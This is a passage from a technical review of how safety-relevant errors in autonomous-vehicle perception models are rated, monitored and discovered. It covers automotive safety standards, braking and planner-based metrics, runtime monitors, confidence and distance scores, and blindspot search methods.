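| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics in road vehicles | Automotive safety integrity level, A to D, or ordinary quality management |
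| ISO 21448 | Hazards from insufficient performance or foreseeable misuse | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for data, development, testing and monitoring |

In IEC 61508, an integrity level applies to a safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high, not to a single input. Each level allows about a tenth as many dangerous failures as the level below. The 2022 paper uses the level numbers as weights, so an image at level 4 counts only four times as much as one at level 1. If the weights instead rose tenfold with each level, from 1 to 1,000, a model wrong only on Image 4 would score 0.17 and a model wrong only on Image 3 would score 0.999.

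ISO 26262 rates each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*). Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival. Exposure runs from E1, very low probability, to E4, high probability. Controllability runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. For hazards rated above S0 and C0, engineers can add the three numbers to get the overall rating. A total of 10 gives D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

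In ISO 26262, "exposure" is the probability that the vehicle is in a situation where a malfunction would be hazardous, whereas the 2022 paper uses the word for the probability of the error itself. A car in a city encounters pedestrian crossings on nearly every trip, so the hazard in Image 4 would probably get E4. With S3 for severity and C3 for controllability, because nobody is at the wheel, the total would be 10 and the rating D, even though the paper's criticality score for the same image is zero.

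Strictly speaking, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and the classifier in Image 4 hasn't malfunctioned. Its hardware and software work as designed, but its training has left it unable to classify this light correctly. ISO 21448 covers such cases. These arguably include the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car's sensors detected a pedestrian but its software misclassified her, and the car killed her. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the standard calls for an assessment of the remaining risk when severity and controllability are both above zero. (They write "or" instead of "and" in two places, but their worked example uses "and".) Exposure isn't considered at this step, so a situation can't be excluded at the start for being rare.

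Researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm give the example of a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and the feature switches on. The hazard is rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, a total of 6, so ISO 26262 requires only quality management. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings require further assessment. The researchers conclude that a low rating under ISO 26262 doesn't show that an AI component is harmless.

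They then use ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, to turn this hazard into requirements for the software that checks the road. The software must classify at least 99% of cases correctly and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The second limit is much stricter, because the software has to produce a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. If confidence drops below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds. A similar rule for traffic lights would not catch Image 4, where the confidence is 0.90.

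Abbaspour and colleagues present these numbers as a proof of concept and report no tests of the software. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers should also link every safety requirement to a dataset requirement. For traffic lights, they could link a limit on false gos at crossings to a minimum number of red lights at crossings in the training and test sets.

### How hard the car would have to brake

A car's speed and distance give a more objective measure of severity than an annotator's impression. If the car approaches an obstacle with closing speed $\Delta v$ at distance $R$, and its systems take time $t$ to react, the constant deceleration it needs to avoid a collision is

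$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R-\Delta v\, t)}$$

Kaul and colleagues use this formula for phantom objects, which the detector reports but don't exist. For missed objects, they also account for the object's acceleration. The same calculation works for a stop line. Suppose the car in Image 4 is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and needs 0.3 seconds to react. If the classifier corrects its answer to red when the car is 50 metres from the line, the car must brake at 2.1 m/s². At 25 metres it must brake at 4.6 m/s², and at 15 metres at 8.9 m/s², close to the limit of its tyres. Kaul and colleagues class braking as critical from 4 m/s² and as an emergency above 6 m/s².

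For each missed object, Kaul and colleagues record the highest deceleration the car would have needed during the miss. For a phantom, they multiply the average deceleration by how long the phantom lasted. One phantom that required 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while another that required 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 m/s. The phantom score has units of speed, but it isn't a realistic estimate of how much speed the car would lose. The highest score was 200 m/s (720 km/h), and a real car would have stopped long before losing that much.

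The table shows their results for cars in nuScenes. Each object counts once, however many frames the error lasted.

| Detector | Missed cars | Critical misses | Phantom cars | Critical phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 |

AB3DMOT reported fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but more of them were critical because they lasted longer. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms but the highest number of critical misses. Which detector is safest depends on how a team weighs needless braking against a late reaction to a real car.

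The number of critical misses is almost certainly too high, because the researchers' first check for possible collisions ignored lanes and road boundaries. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the test car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter geometric check kept only 2% of the missed objects and 1% of the phantoms, though it could overlook collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors worth examining, but not for certifying safety.

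### Measuring how an error changes the plan

Braking formulas don't account for the car's planned motion. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) addressed this in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* by running a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. If the two plans match, the detector's errors don't matter for that scene.

Their planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories. It divides the area around the car into squares of 30 centimetres and estimates the probability that the car will be in each square at a series of moments over the next four seconds. If $p(x)$ is the probability of square $x$ with the true objects and $q(x)$ the probability with the detected ones, the difference at one moment is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

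$$D = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The planning KL-divergence (PKL) is the sum of the divergences at all the moments. It is zero when detection is perfect and grows as the plans differ more. A falsely detected car in a car park barely changes it, while one directly ahead can raise it by making the planner predict a sudden stop.

Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. They showed online workers 75 scenes chosen because the two measures differed on which set of errors was more dangerous. Of 730 responses, 79% matched PKL's ranking. Some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task, so the result is better evidence that PKL matches common intuition than that it predicts accidents.

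PKL measures how much an error changes the plan rather than how much harm it would cause. Suppose a simplified planner assigns a 0.9 probability to stopping at a light detected as red and 0.1 at one detected as green. Mistaking red for green then gives a divergence of 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76, and so does mistaking green for red. A team that wants to penalise the first error more heavily has to add that preference separately. The 2020 planner also received no traffic-light colours, so it couldn't be used on such errors without changes.

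Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether measures of this type predict how well a car drives. They put each of 16 detectors into the same driving system and ran it on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the results, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none. Driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

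| Measure | Driving score | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The planner-based measures did worst, particularly at predicting collisions. Average precision with extra weight for nearby objects did best on collisions, at 0.96, so a crude estimate of harm predicted them better than comparing plans did. The study is small, with 16 detectors (two versions each of eight designs) and one planner. It also measured changes in path instead of PKL and gave the car the true state of every traffic light. Still, it is the most direct test of the idea here, and it suggests that teams should use planner-based scores alongside ordinary ones.

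### Alarms for errors that affect the plan

The measures above require correct labels, which a moving car doesn't have. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, designed an alarm that checks predictions of how other road users will move during driving. The prediction network generates many possible futures, and the planner scores each one, with a higher score when a collision is closer. Moments later, the alarm compares the score for what actually happened with the predicted scores, and goes off if the actual score is among the highest.

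Suppose the network predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane. If the car turns into the automated vehicle's path, the cost jumps and the alarm sounds. If it turns away, the prediction is just as wrong, but the cost falls and no alarm sounds.

The researchers tested this on 260 simulated scenarios containing 2,568 prediction periods, and judged by eye which periods contained a harmful error. On the usual scale for such tests, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, their monitor scored 0.946, compared with 0.693 for an alarm that responded to any unlikely movement. This is good evidence that considering consequences improves an alarm. At its best setting, the monitor missed 7.9% of harmful errors and sounded in 8.4% of harmless periods. But only 3.5% of the periods, about 90, contained a harmful error, so these rates imply roughly 83 correct alarms and 208 false ones.

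Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the idea to perception. Suppose the radar detects an obstacle but the camera doesn't, and the system trusts the camera. A separate program notices the conflict and constructs an alternative scene that includes the obstacle. The monitor then predicts how the current plan would turn out in both scenes. If $A$ is the cost in the scene as perceived, $B$ the cost in the alternative and $\theta$ the highest acceptable cost, the relative risk is

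$$P(B>\theta \mid A\le\theta)$$

Suppose the monitor simulates 100 pairs of futures, and the perceived scene looks acceptable in 95 of them. If the alternative is too dangerous in 38 of those 95, the relative risk is 0.40. An obstacle far from the planned path would give a value near zero, so the car could ignore the conflict.

In tests on 100 simulated perception failures, the monitor's F1 score was twice that of the best existing method. However, it can only assess an error that another part of the system has detected. For Image 4, a second camera or a radio signal reporting red would let the monitor construct the alternative scene. If the classifier is the only source for the colour, nothing contradicts it, so the monitor raises no alarm.

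### Probing the planner with hypothetical objects

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents Decision-Guided Speculative Perception, a method that looks for places where an unseen object would change what the car does, much as a driver checks beside the car before changing lanes. The method doesn't require anyone to notice an error first.

The program works in steps:

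1. A detector examines a small, low-resolution copy of the camera image, and the planner chooses an action from the result.
2. The program inserts a hypothetical object at each point of a grid on the road and records where the planner's action would change.
3. It also lists the detections that justify the current action, such as the truck that is making the car slow down.
4. The detector examines only these parts of the image at higher resolution, and the planner chooses again.
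5. The process repeats until there are no new parts to examine, with a limit of three rounds.

If $S$ is the set of detected objects and $\pi(S)$ the action that the planner chooses, the sensitive places are

$$Z(S)=\{x : \pi(S\cup\{o_x\})\neq\pi(S)\}$$

where $o_x$ is a hypothetical object at position $x$. The main planner in the experiments keeps its speed, slows down if it needs at least 1.0 m/s² of braking, and brakes hard from 3.5 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, a car at 10 m/s that is keeping its speed would react to a stationary object up to 50 metres ahead. Once it is slowing down, only an object within about 14 metres would change its action. If it is already braking hard, no additional object can make it brake harder, so the program checks only the detections that caused the braking.

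Pham Cong and colleagues measured how often the method chose the same action as a detector that examined the whole image at 960 pixels across. They compared the method with whole-image detectors running at lower resolutions. In the table, the "decisive" object is the one that requires the most braking.

| Dataset | 320 pixels, all frames | 512 pixels, all frames | Probing, all frames | 512 pixels, decisive object missed at 320 | Probing, decisive object missed at 320 |
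|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 96.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% | 74.5% | 87.9% |
| Argoverse 2 | 94.7% | 96.4% | 98.2% | 81.1% | 94.3% |
| Argoverse-HD | 91.4% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 77.2% | 94.4% |

The gains over all frames are small because most frames require no braking. The last two columns are more relevant to blindspots. There the method led by 13 to 17 points while processing fewer pixels than the 512-pixel version and only 22% to 27% as many as the 960-pixel detector. It was weaker on pedestrians and cyclists, finding only 24% to 45% of those that mattered for braking and that the low-resolution detector had missed.

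The researchers prove that, for two types of planner, the method always produces the same action as the 960-pixel detector if the detector gives identical results on cropped and whole images and the crops cover every sensitive place. Real images meet these conditions only approximately. The proof also shows only agreement with the 960-pixel detector, which itself makes mistakes. That detector found 2 to 4 percentage points more of the episodes that required braking than the probing method did, but it also braked unnecessarily more often.

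Each version ran in 465 simulated drives in CARLA. The probing method caused 3.1 unnecessary hard brakings per drive, compared with 4.0 for the 960-pixel detector. Preventable collisions occurred in about two drives (0.4%) with the probing method and about five (1.1%) with the detector, which is too few to show a real difference.

The same approach could work for traffic lights. A program could change the reported colour from green to red and check whether the planner would stop. In Image 4 it would, so the light is worth checking again even though the classifier is confident. However, the same is true of nearly every green light on the car's route. Probing identifies errors that would matter, but engineers still need another way to estimate which are likely. Rechecking the light with the same classifier might also produce the same wrong answer.

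### Judging safety from one component

Rajendran and colleagues call safety a system-level concept and state that their risk assessment leaves out the system's other capabilities and interactions. They largely accept the objection that nobody can tell from a picture and a classifier whether an error is dangerous, since that depends on the whole vehicle. They reply that a person can still consider what a mislabelled image might lead to.

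The danger of an error is hard to judge because it depends on the rest of the system. In Image 4, a false green is probably fatal if the car relies on the light alone, but it may be harmless if a separate detector detects the pedestrians and the planner brakes for them whatever the colour. With the hands-off feature, a small error about which road the car is on becomes dangerous only because another part of the system responds by signalling that the driver can let go of the wheel.

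Under the safety standards, engineers start with a vehicle-level hazard, such as entering a crossing on red, and work out what each component must achieve to prevent it. Rajendran and colleagues similarly say their score should reflect requirements from an earlier safety analysis. If a pedestrian detector prevented 99% of the collisions that false greens (red lights classified as green) would otherwise cause, the classifier could make 100 times as many of these errors for the same number of collisions. This holds only if the two components fail independently. Low sun can blind the camera they share, and the detector then offers little protection against the classifier's errors.

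Another answer is to include the planner in the measurement, but the result then applies only to that planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that such scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner. In the probing experiments, Pham Cong and colleagues used image regions chosen for a planner that assumes a straight path with one that follows a curve. On Argoverse 2, agreement with the 960-pixel detector was 94.6%, compared with 97.5% when the regions were chosen for the curved-path planner.

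Testing the complete system avoids both problems but takes much longer. Schreier and colleagues needed three days to test one detector on all their simulated routes, while the offline measures took about four minutes. A simulator also has to reproduce real traffic and sensors well enough for its crashes to be informative.

How much this objection matters depends on how engineers use the severity rating. If they use it to choose images for labelling, a wrong rating wastes some of an annotator's time or delays the labelling of a useful image. If they use it to argue that a car is safe, they also need evidence about everything that happens between the classifier's output and the brakes. They have to reconsider the ratings if they replace the planner, even though the classifier and the images are the same.

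## Whether uncertainty and distance scores catch confident errors

Image 4, the red light that the imaginary classifier classifies as green with 0.90 confidence, gets low scores for both uncertainty and distance. Researchers call an input like this, which a model gets wrong with high confidence, an unknown unknown. An input that the model gets wrong with low confidence is a known unknown.

Researchers disagree about how well automatic scores can detect unknown unknowns. Some expect better uncertainty estimates and distance scores to expose most failures, especially when combined. For example, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors as complementary, and introduces a classifier that draws on advances in both. Others argue that a model's scores contain too little information about its confident errors, so someone has to check the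 labels.

A confidence threshold cannot, by definition, catch errors made with confidence above it. The open questions are how many such errors there are and whether distance or some other signal can detect them without too many false alarms.

### Searching among confident predictions

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) traces many unknown unknowns to systematic bias in the training data. In the paper's example, the training set contains black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes, so the model can ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. The error on image 4 could have a similar cause. If nearly every training picture of a pedestrian crossing showed a green light, the classifier might have learned to treat the stripes on the road as evidence for green.

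Their search method needs only the model's labels and confidences, not its training data. A person supplies the correct label for a limited number of inputs, and the algorithm tries to find as many confident errors as possible within that limit. It searches one "critical class" at a time, meaning a label that has serious consequences when output wrongly, and considers only predictions with confidence above 0.65. For traffic lights the critical class would be green, and the search would include Images 2 and 4. Image 3 would need another search with red as the critical class, and Image 1 falls below the confidence threshold.

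The algorithm first divides the predictions into groups, each with a short description, such as the presence of one image patch and the absence of another. It selects for groups that differ from one another and whose members have similar features and confidences. Finding the best set of groups would take too long, so the algorithm adds one description at a time, choosing whichever covers the most ungrouped inputs relative to a penalty for poor grouping.

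It then has to decide where to spend the labels. Sampling only the group with the most errors so far could overlook a worse one, while sampling every group equally would waste labels on groups without errors. The algorithm draws one input from each group, and after that always draws from the group with the highest value of

$$\bar{u} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the average reward from the group, $n$ is the number of labels used on it, and $T$ is the number used on all groups. A confident error adds one point to the reward, and each label subtracts up to 0.2 points.

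Suppose 4 out of 10 inputs from group A were confident errors, and neither of the 2 inputs from group B was. Leaving out the label costs, group A has a value of 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and group B has a value of 1.58, so the algorithm tries B again even though it has found no confident errors there. If the model is also correct on the next three inputs from B, the algorithm returns to A.

Groups also run out of errors as people label their inputs, so the algorithm gives less weight to old results from a group that has shrunk. If a group had 40 unlabelled inputs when an early result came in and has 20 now, that result counts half as much.

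Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four data sets.

| Data | Critical class | Source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences about films | Positive | Training set lacks some groups of negative sentences |
| 10,000 subjective or objective sentences | Objective | Training set lacks some groups of subjective sentences |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Positive | Model trained on electronics, tested on books |
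| 25,000 photos of cats and dogs | Cat | Training set has only black dogs and no black cats |

The labeling budget covered 20% of the confident predictions. The researchers compared the method with random choice, two rules that picked the inputs furthest from the training data, and a rule that picked the least confident predictions. On every data set, their method came closest to the reward of an ideal search. It beat the two distance rules even though they used the training data and it did not. On the photos, it used more labels on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the training set lacked, than on white cats, which the set included.

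Grouping the data and the rule for choosing among the groups each contributed. Confident errors were 32% to 37% less evenly spread across the groups than across random groups of the same sizes, as measured by entropy. Given the same groups, the new selection rule did better than the standard alternatives on three data sets, but one alternative did slightly better on the Amazon reviews.

This is good evidence that labels can guide a search better than uncertainty or distance among confident predictions, but the test conditions favored the labels. On three of the data sets, the researchers created the bias by removing whole groups of training examples, which makes clustered errors very likely. The confidence rule could not use predictions below 0.65, where uncertainty is most informative. 0.65 is also a low threshold for high confidence, since a calibrated model is wrong 35% of the time at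 that level.

The method also assumes that confident errors occur in particular regions of feature space instead of at random, and that the features available to the search distinguish those regions, even if the model ignored them. If striped crossings cause the classifier's mistakes, finding Image 4 would lead the algorithm to similar pictures. If one mistake came from a scratched lens and another from a reflection in a shop window, finding one would not help the algorithm find the other. The search would also fail if its features didn't record the stripes. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that no algorithm could do better than blind search in that case.

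### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Much of the research on automatic scores concerns out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data. A score can detect these inputs perfectly and still detect errors poorly, as the invented images show.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Image 1, glare | Image 3, two lights; Image 4, pedestrian crossing |
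| **Unfamiliar input** | Image 2, night | A night picture in which the classifier mistakes tail lights for a red signal |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs flags everything in the bottom row, while a perfect error detector flags the right-hand column. On the four invented images, the detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject Image 2, which the model gets right, and accept both images the model gets wrong.

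Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much this difference matters. They paired each of three standard collections of small images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Three sets showed new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had subtle changes designed to fool the network. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector and count the classification errors it caught.

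For new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, even though a network always misclassifies images from a class it wasn't trained to recognize. The detector did worse on the altered images, where it also rejected many correct answers. In one example, a network classified 94% of ordinary images correctly and 80% of moderately brightened ones. Rejecting all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every error.

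The figure for new classes depends heavily on the mix of test images. The network in that example gets about 630 out of 10,000 ordinary images wrong. If the test also includes 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 1,000 images of new classes, it catches 61%. Cars mostly encounter familiar kinds of objects, so the share of errors caught on the road could be lower than in a test with many unfamiliar images.

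Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detection methods and found that their ranking changed with the task. A team that picks a method by its score on a benchmark of unknown objects may therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

Later work on monitoring also distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from wrong predictions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, regardless of how familiar the input is. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, treats unfamiliarity as only a rough proxy for error.

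Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's scores can't reliably detect even unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to look for dogs. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the training hadn't required features that separate dogs from cats. In a test of 14 larger networks, uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Ensembles don't remove the problem, because new classes can still appear even as more training data makes the members agree more closely about the known ones.

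### Ranking predictions by confidence

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, directly tested how well scores detect errors. For each score, they ranked predictions from most to least trustworthy and calculated the error rate among the accepted predictions at every possible threshold. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better.

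Confidence ranks the four invented images in the order 2, 3, 4, 1. Accepting one, two, three and then all four gives error rates of 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, which average out to a score of 0.42. A perfect ranking would put the two correct answers first and score 0.21. Distance ranks the images 4, 3, 1, 2, which puts both errors first and gives the worst possible score, 0.79.

The study covered six image collections, including wildlife photos and medical scans, and methods from four fields that had rarely been compared. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for one large network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday images.

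| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Artificially corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen subtypes of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from a similar collection | 238 | 219 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Across all the collections, none of the published methods consistently beat plain confidence over a realistic range of conditions. Methods designed for unfamiliar inputs had an advantage mainly on entirely new classes, and not always even then. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty brought no clear benefit, as was also the case in the active-learning test at Nvidia.

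Some earlier comparisons may have understated how well confidence catches errors. A computer can round very high probabilities to exactly one, which leaves many predictions tied for the highest confidence. For a network tested on another dataset, CIFAR-10, more precise arithmetic raised the ranking score from 85.9 to 94.9 out of 100.

These results support the use of confidence, but they don't show that it catches confident errors. AURC averages over all thresholds, so a score can do well by ranking most errors low even if it ranks a few dangerous ones high. The study also used only classification tasks and included no driving images.

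### Runtime monitors for driving

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and triggers a response, such as slowing down, when something seems unsafe. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors for perception and distinguishes those inside the perception model from external ones that examine its inputs, inner layers or outputs. The survey found that most research concerns how to detect a bad prediction, and less addresses what the vehicle should do next.

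In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka tested an early monitor for traffic-sign recognition on familiar data. The monitor recorded which combinations of neurons were active for the training images, then issued a warning whenever a new image produced an unseen combination. At one setting, it warned about 4.58% of images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. That is about 25 real errors and 21 false alarms per 1,000 signs. The ratio is impressive, but it doesn't measure how many errors the monitor missed.

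Missed objects are harder to catch. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a monitor for a detector that finds road users in nuScenes laser data. The paper counts a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. A prediction more than 3 metres from the object also counts as a miss. By this strict standard, 918 of the 6,019 test frames (15.25%) were errors.

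Their monitor calculates five statistics, such as the mean and maximum, for each channel in the detector's inner layers. A small network uses the statistics from four consecutive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, to estimate whether the detector has missed something. The ranking scores in the table run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Signal | Ranking score | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of error frames |
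|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance from error-free training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Inner-layer statistics, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Inner-layer statistics, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

Confidence did worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which makes it more likely that at least one gets a very high confidence. However, plain confidence was hard to beat in Jaeger and colleagues' classification tests, so its value evidently depends on the task.

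At the threshold the researchers chose, the confidence monitor caught 98.4% of the error frames, but it also flagged 99% of the frames without errors. *LFA* (2026), which tests monitors for camera-based detectors on the driving datasets KITTI and BDD100K, describes a low miss rate as essential for safety. But a miss rate means little by itself, because a monitor that flags every frame has a miss rate of zero.

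### Missed errors and false alarms

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more errors and causes more false alarms. At the error rate that Yatbaz and colleagues measured, 1,525 of 10,000 frames would contain an error and 8,475 would not. The table applies the false-alarm rates of their best monitor to these frames.

| Target | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
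|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 763 | 762 | 2,026 | 27% |
| 80% | 1,220 | 305 | 4,254 | 22% |
| 90% | 1,373 | 152 | 5,441 | 20% |
| 95% | 1,449 | 76 | 6,433 | 18% |

The monitor would have to raise an alarm in 68% of all frames to catch 90% of the errors. A car that slowed down at each alarm would be nearly useless. Even if the monitor were set to catch only 50% of the errors, it would raise a false alarm in one of every five frames.

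When errors are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. Autoware's traffic-light classifier got about 0.2% of its test images wrong, or 20 in 10,000. A monitor with the same 64% false-alarm rate, set to catch 90% of errors, would catch 18 of those 20 and raise about 6,400 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 357 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.18%.

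Such a monitor is more useful for choosing images to label. At the 50% setting, 27% of the flagged frames contain an error, compared with 15% of randomly chosen frames. An annotator would find nearly twice as many errors in the same number of frames, and a false alarm would waste only a little time.

### Combining scores, sensors and frames

Defenders of automatic scores can reply that a car can use more than one. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) makes the best case for combining confidence with distance. Confidence condenses hundreds of features into one value. In an image network with 768 features, a small change in any of 767 independent directions leaves the confidence practically unchanged, so two images can have the same confidence but very different features.

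The CANARY method first removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. These mainly carry the differences between classes, which confidence already reflects. It then measures the distance, in the remaining directions, from the new image to correctly classified training images with the same predicted label. Finally, it combines this distance with confidence, using a weight chosen on ordinary images.

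Shin and Kim tested five networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, under many kinds of change. In 382 of 385 combinations of network and condition, CANARY ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone. This result qualifies Jaeger and colleagues' finding, because a distance score can add information that confidence lacks. The gains were largest where confidence ranked errors poorly. In a comparison of two versions of one network, they were only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points.

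Li and colleagues found no consistent benefit from combining confidence with Mahalanobis distance. But they were trying to detect new classes, so their result doesn't contradict CANARY's success in detecting errors.

CANARY might catch Image 4. The image's low distance score comes from comparing it with the whole training set, whereas CANARY would compare it only with images labelled green, where a red light could stand out. But if the classifier did learn that stripes mean green, the network may have kept little information that distinguishes this image from an ordinary crossing with a green light. In that case, the combined score would not flag it either.

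A second sensor provides evidence from outside the network. Suppose two cameras with separate classifiers each misread 20 lights in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both misread the same light only about 0.04 times in 10,000, so comparing their outputs exposes nearly every error. If they share a tenth of their errors, comparing outputs misses 2 in 10,000, 50 times as many. Classifiers trained on the same biased pictures would probably share their unknown unknowns in particular. Yatbaz and colleagues say that extra sensors used only for monitoring are not always worth their cost.

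Comparing frames over time needs no extra sensor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a monitor that checks for labels that flip and objects that disappear between frames. If the classifier's output for Image 4 changed from green to red and back as the car approached, such a monitor could raise an alarm. In the nuScenes test, using four frames instead of one improved the result slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704. This approach is weak against errors that persist across frames. If the classifier outputs green in every frame because every frame contains the stripes, the consistency makes the wrong output look more reliable.

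To settle the dispute, researchers would need to label a large random sample of driving images, because a sample selected by uncertainty or distance would leave out the confident errors that those scores miss. With an error rate of 0.2%, 100,000 images would contain about 200 errors. If a quarter of those had a confidence above 0.9, the 50 confident errors would be enough to estimate the share that a monitor catches to within about 14 percentage points.

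The researchers could then set every monitor to a false-alarm rate low enough for driving, such as one frame in 1,000, and count how many of those 50 errors each one caught. They could also run the search by Lakkaraju and colleagues on the same images with a fixed number of labels. If combined scores caught nearly all the confident errors, engineers would have a strong case for relying on them. If the scores caught few and the search found many more, engineers would have good reason to use part of their labelling budget on predictions that look safe.

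## Whether people are needed to find blindspots

In the search by Lakkaraju and colleagues, an algorithm selects the inputs and people only label them. Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining work needs a person.

One side holds that people must supply the concepts needed to find blindspots. Someone who doesn't know that a traffic light governs particular lanes could study the classifier's output for Image 3 at length without seeing what went wrong. Rajendran and colleagues rely on this view when they collect ambiguity ratings from annotators.

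The other side argues that a labelled test set already shows where a model fails. If many failures share a cause, the images should resemble one another, so software can group them before anyone guesses the concept. People then only have to look at each group and describe it. Human intuition about where to search also doesn't always help, since the experts who picked night images for Haussmann and colleagues did no better than an ensemble of models.

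Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give this second position a precise form. They define a blindspot as a coherent set of images on which a classifier does significantly worse than on the rest of the data. "Coherent" means that a single concept a person can understand unites the images. If $f$ is the classifier, $D$ the labelled data, $\Psi$ the set of images and $p$ a measure of performance such as accuracy, the condition is

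$$p(f,\Psi) \ll p(f, D\setminus\Psi)$$

Unlike the definitions by Rajendran and colleagues, this definition requires actual errors, and enough of them to form a pattern. An error on image 4 alone would not count as a blindspot, but repeated errors on red lights at pedestrian crossings might.

### How software groups a model's errors

A blindspot discovery method takes a trained classifier and labelled images that engineers kept out of its training, and returns a ranked list of groups. PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues designed, handles one class at a time. To look for green lights that the classifier misses, engineers would give it all the test images whose correct label is green. The program then works in five steps:

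1. It records each image's features in the classifier's last inner layer, and the probability that the classifier gives to green.
2. It compresses the features to two numbers, so that each image becomes a point on a flat map with similar images close together.
3. It adds the probability of green as a third coordinate, multiplied by a small weight.
4. It fits a set of bell-shaped clouds to the points. Each cloud is a group, and a statistical rule chooses how many to use.
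5. It ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

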